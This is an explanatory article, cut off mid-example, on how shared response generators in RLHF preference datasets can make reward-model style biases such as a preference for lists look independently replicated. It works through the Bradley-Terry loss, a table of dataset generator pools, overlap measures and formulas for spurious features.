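# Shared response generators in preference datasets and their effect on reward-model findings

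## How preference pairs are made and what a reward model learns from them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of language model training. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward model has to learn from examples, usually preference pairs. A preference pair holds two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one as chosen (the better) and the other as rejected. A preference dataset is a collection of these pairs, often tens or hundreds of thousands.

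In most preference datasets, a language model, here called a generator, produces the responses. Dataset builders tend to pick generators from the same limited set, so two datasets that look unrelated can contain text from the same few models, with the same stylistic quirks. Reward models trained on these datasets may then share a bias, such as scoring bulleted lists highly, and readers who see that bias reported twice may mistake the second report for independent confirmation.

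### One prompt through the pipeline

A dataset builder sends a prompt, such as "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", to several generators and keeps one response from each. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four generators at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt and had GPT-4 score the responses.

An annotator, which may be a person, a language model or a fixed rule, scores the responses. Some annotators rate each response alone, say from 1 to 5. Others compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most of this detail is lost before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a simple way to turn ratings into pairs, which is to match the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point comparison scale, but even that was reduced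 to a binary label. If the four carpet answers score 4.5, 4, 3 and 2, the dataset may pair the 4.5 with the 4 or with the 2. The label is the same in both cases, and the other two answers are dropped.

"Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. Lambert points out that both responses can be correct, or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

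Some dataset builders skip the judging. In mathematics, they can use a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler method, which pairs responses from a large and a small model in the same family and always labels the large model's response as chosen. The label therefore records only which model wrote the response.

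### Three distributions

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the whole process as a product of three probability distributions. With p for the prompt, r_A and r_B for the two responses and y for the label:

Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

The first factor covers what people ask, the second covers which responses are generated for a given prompt, and the third covers which response the annotator picks, given the prompt and responses. Shared generators concern the second factor. Two teams can differ completely in the first and third factors and still draw their responses from the same generators.

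The second factor can change how the responses in a dataset's pairs differ. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 language models, while Community Alignment prompted a single model for four candidates with diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that the PRISM pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all, while the Community Alignment pairs kept a fairly steady style and differed in content. They think the sampling is the likely reason. They call the features that vary within a dataset's pairs its measurable preferences, and the features that predict the label its expressed preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that if every rejected response is obviously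 bad, a model trained on the data may learn a coarse preference about format and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

### What the loss can and cannot pick up

Why the contrast within a pair matters so much follows from the mathematics of the training objective. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

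Here r(a) is the reward model's score for response a. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Training changes the scores much more in the second case. This is ordinary logistic regression with the score difference as its input.

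The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to the carpet question changes no probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Two reward functions give exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

The same cancellation applies to features of the text. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is a sum of two parts, w·f + q. Let f be 1 if the response contains a list and 0 if it doesn't, let w be the number of points a list earns, and let q stand for everything else. The gap within a pair is then

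w · [f(chosen) − f(rejected)] + q(chosen) − q(rejected)

and the slope of the loss with respect to w is

−σ(−gap) · [f(chosen) − f(rejected)]

If only the chosen response has a list, the bracket equals 1 and training raises w. If only the rejected response has one, the bracket equals −1 and training lowers w. If both or neither have a list, the bracket is 0 and w doesn't change. Even a million pairs in which both responses contain a list therefore carry no information about whether annotators like lists. Curci and colleagues similarly reason that a marker the task requires, such as a symbol before the final answer, can't help anyone tell two responses apart when both contain it.

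Real reward models are neural networks, not simple sums, so training on other things can still shift their score for lists. More contrast between paired responses also doesn't always produce a better reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared reward models trained only on pairs of fairly dissimilar responses with models trained on a random sample of the same size. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, often did better when trained on the dissimilar pairs, but the choice made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

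A problem arises when chosen responses contain lists much more often than rejected ones, because the loss doesn't record why a response won. The annotators may like lists, or they may like accuracy and the more accurate generator happens to write lists. In the second case, a reward model that could measure accuracy perfectly would not need w, because q would already explain every label. But a list is far easier to detect than a mistake about wool, so in practice the model is likely to give lists some of the credit for accuracy.

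The Bradley–Terry model came from rating players in games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it remains unclear why the model should suit language-model responses, when each response is compared with so few others. Whether or not it does, terms common to both scores cancel under any loss that depends only on the difference between them.

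Many experiments on preference data use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, instead of training a separate reward model. DPO computes an implicit reward from the language model itself, β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). This measures how much more probable the response y to prompt x is under the model in training, π, than under a fixed reference model, π_ref, scaled by a constant β. This reward replaces r in the same loss, so DPO also learns only from the differences within pairs.

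### When agreement counts as replication

Researchers treat a result that recurs across datasets as stronger than a result from one, and they're usually right to, because each dataset has its own quirks and unrelated quirks seldom produce the same result. Movva and colleagues, for example, found across multiple datasets that structured formatting was preferred to plain paragraphs. This matched earlier work, which they took as a useful check on their method.

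In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) argue that a study replicates an earlier claim only if a matching result would raise confidence in the claim and a conflicting result would lower it. They reject the usual definition of replication as repeating the procedure. They also distinguish replication from reproducibility (rerunning the same analysis on the same data) and robustness (running a different analysis on the same data).

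Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, argue that agreement between approaches strengthens a conclusion when their main sources of bias are unrelated. One of their examples is the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart disease. Researchers can estimate it from a randomised trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, or from a study of people who carry gene variants that act on the same biological path as statins. The designs differ, but if statins also affect the heart by some route other than cholesterol, the gene variants probably do too, and both estimates will be off for the same reason. Lawlor and colleagues would therefore not treat the two as independent evidence.

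For preference data, independence would mean different prompts, generators and annotators, one for each factor in the product above. It would also mean different base models, because a reward model normally starts as a copy of an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They compared the scores these models gave to one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. So two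 teams that share only a base model could reach the same finding because of that model, not because of their annotators.

Complete independence is probably rare. Shen and colleagues observe that reward models are often trained on a small number of public datasets. Lambert writes that human preference data is so expensive that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

### Two teams, two generators, one finding

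Suppose one team collects cooking questions and hires home cooks to label the responses, while another collects questions about tax forms and hires accountants. The teams don't know of each other, but both sample one response from generator A and one from generator B for every prompt. A puts a list in 80% of its responses and B in 10%. The annotators don't care about lists, but both groups pick A's response 70% of the time because A makes fewer mistakes.

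In 74% of pairs, exactly one response will contain a list: 72% where only A wrote one (0.8 × 0.9) and 2% where only B did (0.2 × 0.1). The response with the list wins in 51 of those 74. Both teams therefore find that lists win about 69% of the time, and both report that raters like lists. Their results match almost exactly despite different prompts and annotators because they reflect the same fact about A and B, so they are not two independent findings.

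The second team has replicated the finding that reward models score lists highly after training on pairs from A and B. Its result adds very little evidence that raters like lists, because it would have come out the same way whether or not they do.

The raters might like lists anyway. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48%, which differences between generators can't explain because one model wrote every candidate. The two imaginary teams can't tell from their own data whether their raters like lists. A third team could tell by using a pair of generators in which the heavy list-writer makes more mistakes and wins only 30% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged. The response with the list should then win about 31% of the pairs where only one has a list if raters are indifferent to lists, and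 more if they like them.

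## Listing the models behind each dataset and measuring the overlap

The two imaginary teams used the same two generators, but you couldn't tell that from their prompts or annotators. Real datasets use anywhere from one generator to a few dozen, and it's hard to guess from the datasets' descriptions how much their generators overlap. Measuring the overlap requires a list of the generators in each dataset, the share of responses each one supplied, and a rule for comparing the lists.

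### Finding the list

UltraFeedback's generators are easy to list because Cui and colleagues name all 17 in the main text of their paper. Three are commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Google's Bard. Ten are Meta's Llama 2 chat models or other teams' adaptations of LLaMA and Llama 2, including Vicuna, Alpaca and three sizes of WizardLM. The other four are MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B. For each response, the team also gave the model a randomly drawn principle to follow, on a theme such as honesty or helpfulness. Two responses from one model can differ because of these instructions, so a full record of a pool should include the prompts as well as the model names.

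Other papers only outline their model pools in the main text. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained an open family of models. They write that they updated UltraFeedback's pool by moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, adding strong newer models and replacing models they could no longer get, such as WizardLM. The full list of 22 external models is in an appendix, and only MPT-30B-Chat is also in UltraFeedback, although the main text might lead a reader to expect many shared models.

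OLMo 2 is another Ai2 model family that followed the Tülu 3 recipe. The main text of its paper puts the pool at 20 models, but the appendix lists only 19 external ones. The missing model is presumably OLMo 2 itself, since the dataset also includes on-policy responses, meaning responses from the model in training.

Even a list that names every model can leave out versions. Lambert and colleagues specify the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as their annotator, but give no version when they list GPT-4o as a generator. Companies update commercial models without changing their names, so two datasets that both list GPT-4 may contain text from different models.

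Relying on second-hand descriptions of a dataset is risky. HelpSteer2 is a small preference dataset from Nvidia with human ratings. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, a comparison of five open preference datasets, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write that its responses came mainly from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) write that ShareGPT supplied most of the prompts, and that people and six language models (five of Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mixtral-8x7B) wrote the responses. The first account implies that ChatGPT wrote most of the responses, and the second implies that it wrote none. The second is more credible because it names the models, but HelpSteer2's own paper is the source to check.

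The best evidence is a field in the data that names the model behind each response. UltraFeedback's release has one, as does a 2023 release from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Counting rows gives each model's share, and the shares can be far from equal. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for 4.5 million pairs about tool calling, in which a model must call the right function with the right arguments. Six small models wrote the rejected responses. The published counts add up to a 21% share for Qwen3-0.6B and only 13% for Granite-4.1-3B. The team discarded responses that matched the reference answer, which probably removed more responses from the more capable models.

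Some datasets combine older ones and drop the record of which model wrote each response. Djuhera and colleagues note that Tülu 3's preference data draws on several earlier collections without metadata for each sample. An exact text search can recover some model names, because a response may also appear in a dataset that kept its model field. For the rest, the best estimate weights each source dataset's pool of models by the number of pairs it supplied. If some generators are still unknown, the overlap can only be given as a range. For example, if 20% of responses have no known generator and 30% are known to come from shared models, the overlap is between 30% and 50%.

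### Fifteen pools

| Dataset | Date | Generators | How responses enter | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 2022 | Several versions of Anthropic's own models | Two per turn of a conversation | People |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 17 | Four at random per prompt | GPT-4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 2023 onwards | 20 in the 2023 release; the pool keeps changing | Two per prompt | Visitors to the site |
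| Nectar (UC Berkeley) | 2023 | Five named models, plus responses from older datasets | Seven per prompt | GPT-4 |
| Orca pairs (Intel) | 2023 | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 (chosen), Llama 2 13B Chat (rejected) | Fixed roles | None |
| PRISM | 2024 | 21 | Up to four per opening prompt | The people who wrote the prompts |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Peking University) | 2024 | Three Alpaca-style models, all built on Llama | Two per prompt | People, with help from GPT-4 |
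| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia) | 2024 | Six, plus human writers | Two per prompt | People |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Undisclosed | Two models per prompt; a weekly refresh of the pool for multimodal data | People |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2) | 2024 | 22, plus the model in training | Four at random per prompt | GPT-4o |
| OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 2024 | 19, plus the models in training | As in Tülu 3 | GPT-4o |
| Skywork-Reward 80K | 2024 | 19, plus human writers | Mixture of seven datasets | People, GPT-4 and a reward model |
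| HelpSteer3 (Nvidia) | 2025 | 17 | Two per prompt | People |
| UltraMix | 2025 | Not recorded for most pairs | Mixture of five datasets | Mixed |
| TOUMAII | 2026 | Three large models (chosen), six small ones (rejected) | Fixed roles | None |

The dataset name doesn't identify a specific pool of models for Chatbot Arena or Llama 3. Two studies that used Chatbot Arena votes from different years may have had few models in common, so an entry for a changing pool needs a date range.

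GPT models are in more than half of these pools. In UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the annotator is also one of the generators, so it sometimes scores its own responses.

### Equal sampling doesn't give equal shares

UltraFeedback's random draw gave each of the 17 models roughly 15,000 responses, or 6% of the total. But a preference pair keeps only two of the four responses to a prompt. Lambert and colleagues pair the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one, which changes the models' shares considerably.

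Suppose the 17 models have a strict order of quality and the annotator always ranks them correctly. The best model is among the four for 4/17 of prompts, and it wins every time. It therefore supplies 24% of all chosen responses, although it wrote only 6% of the original ones. In general, the model ranked k-th wins when the other three all come from the models below it, which has the probability

C(17 − k, 3) / C(17, 4)

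where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m items from n. The top four models together supply 70% of the chosen responses, and the bottom three never supply one. The weakest model supplies about 8% of the rejected responses.

Real ratings are noisier, and the models' ranking changes from prompt to prompt, so the real imbalance is smaller but in the same direction. Even with a pool of 17 models, most of the chosen responses can come from a few of them, and two datasets that share only their strongest generators may have more in common than you would expect from their model lists. If the data records which model wrote each response, it's worth counting the chosen and rejected responses separately.

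On-policy responses also need a separate count. In the mix that Lambert and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model, 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs contain one response from the model being trained. Those responses make up 3.6% of all responses, slightly less than the average external model's share.

### Sampled roles and fixed roles

UltraFeedback has sampled roles, meaning that any generator's response can be chosen or rejected, because the annotator decides after the responses are written. In a dataset with fixed roles, the builder decides beforehand which source supplies the chosen response.

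In Intel's Orca pairs, a well-known example, the chosen response always comes from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and the rejected one from Llama 2 13B Chat. The large-model and small-model pairs that Curci and colleagues tested follow the same rule.

When one model always supplies the chosen response and another always supplies the rejected one, every habit that distinguishes the two models correlates with the label. This happens whether or not anyone prefers the habit, because nobody compared the responses. If GPT-4 supplies the chosen responses and uses "certainly" more often than Llama 2, the word predicts the chosen response throughout the dataset.

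TOUMAII shows how this can affect a trained model. Pötzsch and colleagues took each chosen response from an existing collection of tool-calling conversations and each rejected response from a small Granite, Qwen or Gemma model. The chosen responses always contain a function call, but the rejected ones often don't. Up to 75% of those from the smallest generator contained no usable call. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four separate samples of the data. It became better at making a call when one was relevant (from 81% to 88%) but worse at recognising that no available function fitted the request (from 76% to an average of 68%). They attribute this increased tendency to make calls to the absence of examples in which no call is appropriate. In other words, the dataset never pairs a good response without a call against a bad response with one.

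Even when one model supplies a response to every pair, its response can be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. In the on-policy part of Tülu 3's data, for example, the model in training always supplies one of the two responses, and GPT-4o decides which one is preferred.

Whether a response is chosen or rejected can also depend on something other than the model that wrote it. In OffsetBias, a dataset meant to counter known biases in reward models, the rejected responses come from strong models and look well written but contain specific errors. For WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, Liu and colleagues treated a refusal as the chosen response if the request was harmful and as the rejected one if it was harmless.

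In the Magpie datasets, one Llama model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. As in Community Alignment, differences between generators can't explain any pattern in the pairs, but the way ArmoRM scores responses still can.

### Older pools inside newer datasets

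A mixture inherits the pools of its parts. If part k supplies a fraction w_k of the pairs, and generator g wrote a share p_k(g) of the responses in that part, then its share of the mixture is

p(g) = Σ_k w_k · p_k(g)

Skywork-Reward 80K is a good example because Liu and colleagues publish the sizes and generators of its parts. Of its 81,973 pairs, 7,221 come from HelpSteer2, 8,504 from OffsetBias and 6,709 from WildGuardMix. The remaining 59,539 come from four Magpie sets, each generated by a single Llama model.

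Two of the 19 models named in the parts wrote 70% of the responses, with Llama 3.1 70B writing 36% and Llama 3.1 405B writing 34%. Human writers and the other 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mixtral and an early OLMo, wrote the remaining 30%.

These proportions partly reflect a manual choice. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored responses from Llama 3 8B above those from the two 70B models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so they subtracted 0.1 from all the 8B scores and 0.05 from the Llama 3 70B scores before selecting the best pairs. Only 42 of the 98,000 pairs in the 8B set were selected, a share no one could have predicted from a list of generators.

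The models behind UltraMix, which Djuhera and colleagues built from the five datasets they compared, are harder to list because 81% of its 190,000 pairs come from the Tülu 3 dataset, which has no model field. Those pairs still set a minimum for the overlap. They number about 154,000, or 56% of the 272,898 pairs in the Tülu 3 dataset, so the same responses, and therefore the same generators, make up at least 56% of both datasets.

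UltraFeedback also influenced UltraMix indirectly. Only 4% of UltraMix's pairs come directly from UltraFeedback, but Djuhera and colleagues kept a pair only if the reward model FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one, and FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback. Responses from UltraFeedback's 17 generators therefore affected which pairs from other sources were kept. No measure of pool overlap detects this, so an inventory should also record which reward models filtered or labelled the data and what those models were trained on.

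### Three measures of overlap

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, the number of generators two pools share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This overlap measure needs only the two datasets' lists of generators, and it gives every generator the same weight. In Skywork-Reward 80K, Llama 3.1 70B would count as much as a model that wrote 1% of the responses.

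Share-weighted overlap corrects this. For each generator, take the smaller of its two shares, then add these up:

O = Σ_g min(p_A(g), p_B(g))

O ranges from 0, when the pools share no generators, to 1, when they have the same generators in the same proportions. If both datasets had the same number of responses, O would be the largest fraction of responses in one dataset that could each be paired with a different response from the same generator in the other.

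Both measures treat Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B as unrelated, even though models from one family often produce similar text. The third measure adds up the shares within each model family, then applies the same formula to families. It can't be lower than the second, because grouping models can add matches but never remove them.

### UltraFeedback against OLMo 2

MPT-30B-Chat is the only exact match between the 17 generators of UltraFeedback and the 19 external generators of OLMo 2. The two lists contain 35 different models, so the Jaccard index is 1/35, or 3%. If every model in a pool supplied an equal share of the responses, MPT-30B-Chat supplied 1/17 of UltraFeedback's and 1/19 of OLMo 2's. The weighted overlap is the smaller share, 1/19, or 5%.

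By family, the comparison looks quite different:

| Family | UltraFeedback | OLMo 2 | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Llama 2 | 10/17 (58.8%) | 2/19 (10.5%) | 10.5% |
| MPT | 1/17 (5.9%) | 2/19 (10.5%) | 5.9% |
| GPT | 2/17 (11.8%) | 1/19 (5.3%) | 5.3% |
| Falcon | 1/17 (5.9%) | 1/19 (5.3%) | 5.3% |
| All others | 3/17 (17.6%) | 13/19 (68.4%) | 0% |
| **Total** | | | **27%** |

The two Llama-based models in OLMo 2's pool are versions of Tülu 2, which Ai2 built on Llama 2. Most of the other models come from families that UltraFeedback doesn't use, such as Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Phi.

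The same method gives these figures for all three pairings, again with equal shares and without the on-policy responses:

| Pools compared | Jaccard index | Weighted overlap, exact model | Weighted overlap, family |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback and OLMo 2 | 1/35 (3%) | 1/19 (5%) | 27% |
| UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 | 1/38 (3%) | 1/22 (5%) | 38% |
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 | 15/26 (58%) | 15/22 (68%) | 72% |

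Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 share 15 generators. OLMo 2 uses only models with permissive licences. It omits seven of Tülu 3's generators (three Llama models, three InternLM models and the largest Qwen model) and adds four small models.

The family figures depend on how models are grouped. The overlap between UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 is 38% if all Llama models, from the first to version 3.1, count as one family. It drops to 24% if Llama 3 and 3.1 count as a new family because Meta trained them from scratch. Grouping Bard and Gemma as one Google family would raise the overlap between UltraFeedback and OLMo 2 from 27% to 33%.

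Training data also makes it harder to group models into families. Vicuna is built on LLaMA, but its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so its style may be closer to GPT's than to Llama's. Ai2 fine-tuned the on-policy generators for the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 datasets on largely the same examples, although the first starts from Llama 3.1 and the second from OLMo 2. Because there is no neutral way to group such models, any figure calculated by family should be reported with the grouping used, and preferably with a second figure under another reasonable grouping.

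Djuhera and colleagues offer some informal support for looking at model families. Many prompts appear in both UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's data, with different responses. They describe the differences as generally minor and mostly stylistic, and suggest that similar model families are the likely reason. They didn't test this explanation, and minor differences in style can still have a large effect on a reward model. But the responses seemed much the same to them even though the two pools share only one generator, which we wouldn't expect from either of the exact-model measures.

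### Choosing a measure

The Jaccard index suits a first look, when the shares are unknown, and a dataset builder can use it to check how many generators in a planned pool are new. Exact-model overlap is the right measure when a finding may come from one model's peculiarity, such as a stock phrase that only a particular version of GPT-4 uses. For most claims about replication, the family measure is safer. Models in the same family can share habits such as long answers or heavy use of lists, so a low exact-model figure could make two datasets look more independent than they are.

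None of the three measures distinguishes between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose generator A always writes the chosen response and B the rejected one in one dataset, and the reverse is true in another. Every measure would give an overlap of 100%, yet a reward model would learn opposite preferences from the two datasets. Where the data allow it, calculating the overlap separately for chosen and rejected responses solves this problem, and in this example both figures would be zero.

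A high overlap is also a bigger problem when the datasets share prompts and annotators. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 share about 70% of their pools by either weighted measure. They also share many prompts, and the same version of GPT-4o labelled both. A bias found in reward models trained on each dataset is therefore close to a single finding. UltraFeedback and OLMo 2 make a better test because their family overlap is only about 27% and their annotators differ, though both annotators are GPT models and OLMo 2 reuses UltraFeedback's prompts.

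## Calculating which style differences a pool will produce

Two datasets that share response generators may share biases. To predict which biases they share, you also need to know how often each generator shows a given habit and how often its responses win. Curci and colleagues give formulas for this prediction. They wanted to explain why DPO tends to do worse with responses from one large and one small model than with responses from a varied pool, but the arithmetic applies to any preference dataset.

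They treat a habit as a yes-or-no feature, like the list in the earlier scoring example. A model should learn to prefer some features, such as correctness and safety, and to ignore others, such as formatting, which they call spurious. The choice of category is partly a matter of taste, since a cook may want a numbered list in a recipe, but the arithmetic is the same for both categories.

A generator's propensity for a feature is the share of its responses that have it. Single-feature accuracy measures how well the feature alone identifies the chosen response. Guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both or neither have it:

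accuracy = P(only the chosen response has it) + ½ · P(both or neither have it)

An accuracy of 50% means the feature doesn't help predict the label, and Curci and colleagues want every spurious feature to score 50%. If a feature is more common in rejected responses, its accuracy falls below 50% and its absence predicts the label better, so they report the higher of the two figures. For example, an accuracy of 40% for "has a list" becomes 60% for "has no list".

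### One fixed pair of generators

Suppose a dataset has fixed roles and only two generators. Let P(1,0) be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, P(0,1) the share in which only the rejected one has it, and P(1,1) the share in which both do. All the remaining pairs are ties, so

accuracy = P(1,0) + ½ · [1 − P(1,0) − P(0,1)] = ½ + ½ · [P(1,0) − P(0,1)]

Now add P(1,1) to both terms in the last bracket, which leaves their difference unchanged. P(1,0) + P(1,1) is the chosen generator's propensity, and P(0,1) + P(1,1) is the rejected generator's. With the convention of reporting the higher figure, this gives

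accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_chosen − p_rejected|

If the chosen generator uses lists in 80% of its responses and the rejected one in 30%, the propensity gap is 0.5 and the accuracy is 75%.

Curci and colleagues derive this by assuming that the two responses to a prompt are independent, which is doubtful, because a prompt that asks for a list will usually get one from both generators. Fortunately, the derivation above doesn't need the assumption. Here is the same example with independent responses, and again with the strongest possible link, where the chosen generator writes a list every time the rejected one does:

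| | Only chosen has a list | Only rejected has a list | Both or neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56% | 6% | 38% | 75% |
| Strongest link | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The link does affect another common statistic, the win rate among pairs where exactly one response has a list, which is 90% in the top row and 100% in the bottom row. The 69% that the two imaginary teams found earlier was this kind of win rate, and it becomes an accuracy of 64% when ties count as half. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing which statistic each one reports.

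Collecting more pairs doesn't remove the style gap, because the gap comes from the two generators. A larger dataset only gives the reward model more evidence for the same shortcut.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley–Terry loss would teach an ideal reward model here. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, the ideal score for response y to prompt x is

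r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)]

where p₊ is the probability that the chosen source writes y and p₋ is the probability that the rejected source does. With one generator in each role, the score therefore measures which generator probably wrote the response. Quality counts only to the extent that it helps to tell the two apart.

If all prompts were alike and a reward model could detect only whether a response contained a list, it would score a response with a list log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and one without a list log(0.2/0.7), or −1.25. The difference of 2.23 corresponds to a 90% probability of winning, which matches the win rate in the top row of the table. As Pukdee and colleagues mention, separate "good" and "bad" generators can produce data that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, but a reward model can achieve that fit by learning which generator wrote each response.

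Several habits together can identify the chosen response more often than any one of them. Three unrelated features, each with rates of 0.8 and 0.3, would do so in about 90% of pairs, compared with 75% for each alone. Curci and colleagues could separate the responses of one real pair of models almost perfectly by formatting.

### Gaps that cancel across domains

A propensity is an average over all prompts, and an average can hide a lot. Curci and colleagues therefore apply the same formula within each domain, meaning a set of prompts such as mathematics problems or coding tasks:

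accuracy in domain D = ½ + ½ · |p_chosen in D − p_rejected in D|

Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are casual chat. The chosen generator uses lists in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the rejected generator does the opposite. The gap in list use is +0.6 in mathematics and −0.6 in chat. Each generator uses lists in half of its responses overall, so the dataset appears to have no difference in list use and the accuracy is 50%, even though the accuracy within each domain is 80%.

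A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to reward lists in mathematics and penalise them in chat. Curci and colleagues point out that many style markers are specific to one domain, such as the LaTeX command that boxes a final answer. Splitting the prompts into finer groups can reveal larger gaps, but the average size of the gap across groups can't be smaller than the overall gap.

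This also makes failed replications harder to interpret. Suppose two teams use the same two generators, with the same rates and fixed roles, but one team's dataset is 90% mathematics and the other's is 90% chat. Lists predict the chosen response with 74% accuracy in the first dataset and 26% in the second. The teams would report opposite preferences, so a disagreement between two datasets doesn't show that their generators differ.

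Annotators may also have real preferences that change with the domain. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which is probably more desirable in a summary than in creative writing. The domain formula shows how much of a pattern the generators could produce, but it can't rule out that annotators share the preference.

### From a pair to a pool

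When any generator can write either response, the gap changes from pair to pair. A heavy list-writer may supply the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to the next. Curci and colleagues show that the accuracy for the whole dataset then depends on the average gap, with plus and minus signs kept:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |mean of (p_chosen − p_rejected)|

It's easier to use this with the match-ups written out. If generators i and j meet in a share s of all pairs, and i wins a fraction w of those meetings, they contribute

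s · (2w − 1) · (p_i − p_j)

to the mean gap. The factor 2w − 1 is i's share of wins minus its share of losses. Two evenly matched generators contribute nothing, however different their styles, and neither do two generators with the same propensity, however lopsided their results.

The bias disappears when the generators of the chosen responses are, on average, no more likely to produce the spurious feature than the generators of the rejected ones. Curci and colleagues derive this result by assuming that the annotator judges only by features that ought to matter, and that the spurious feature is uncorrelated with those features across the pool.

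Real annotators often break the assumption about judging. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a formatting feature and removed only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text about 90% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. If an annotator likes lists, generator A's winning responses will contain more lists than A's responses overall. The formula uses A's overall rate, so it misses this effect.

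*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses "generator-level delta" for the difference in capability between two models and "sample-level delta" for the difference in quality between two particular responses. It warns that the sample-level delta can vary enormously among pairs from the same two models. Style differences can vary in the same way. The pool formula predicts the bias that comes from which generator wins and leaves out any selection among a single generator's responses. With fixed roles there is no such selection, so the prediction is exact.

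The assumption about correlation fails when stronger models share a style. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example that stronger models may write longer answers on average. In that case, mixing more models won't bring the accuracy to 50%. Curci and colleagues attribute this to the models that exist rather than to the sampling method, and say it doesn't obviously get worse in a small pool or better in a large one. They leave a full account to future work.

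A rough calculation suggests that a larger pool of models reduces accidental correlations between list use and quality but not systematic ones. Suppose each model's list rate is a random number between 0 and 1, the better model always wins, and every match-up is equally common. If list rates are unrelated to quality, the typical size of the mean gap in list rate between winners and losers is 0.33 with two models and about 0.07 with 17, so the accuracy of predicting the winner from list use alone drops from 67% to 53%. If list rates rise in step with quality, the expected gap is 0.33 for both pools.

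Systematic style differences are more worrying for replication than quirks of one pair of models. Such a quirk can only recur in datasets that use those models, and an inventory of generators will reveal it. But a style common to most strong models of a given year will appear in almost every dataset from that year, including datasets whose pools share no models or model families.

### An illustration with two datasets

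In this hypothetical example, two teams build datasets from the same three generators. Generator A uses lists in 80% of its responses, B in 50% and C in 20%. A beats B 70% of the time, A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. Each match-up supplies a third of the pairs, and the label depends only on which generator wrote each response.

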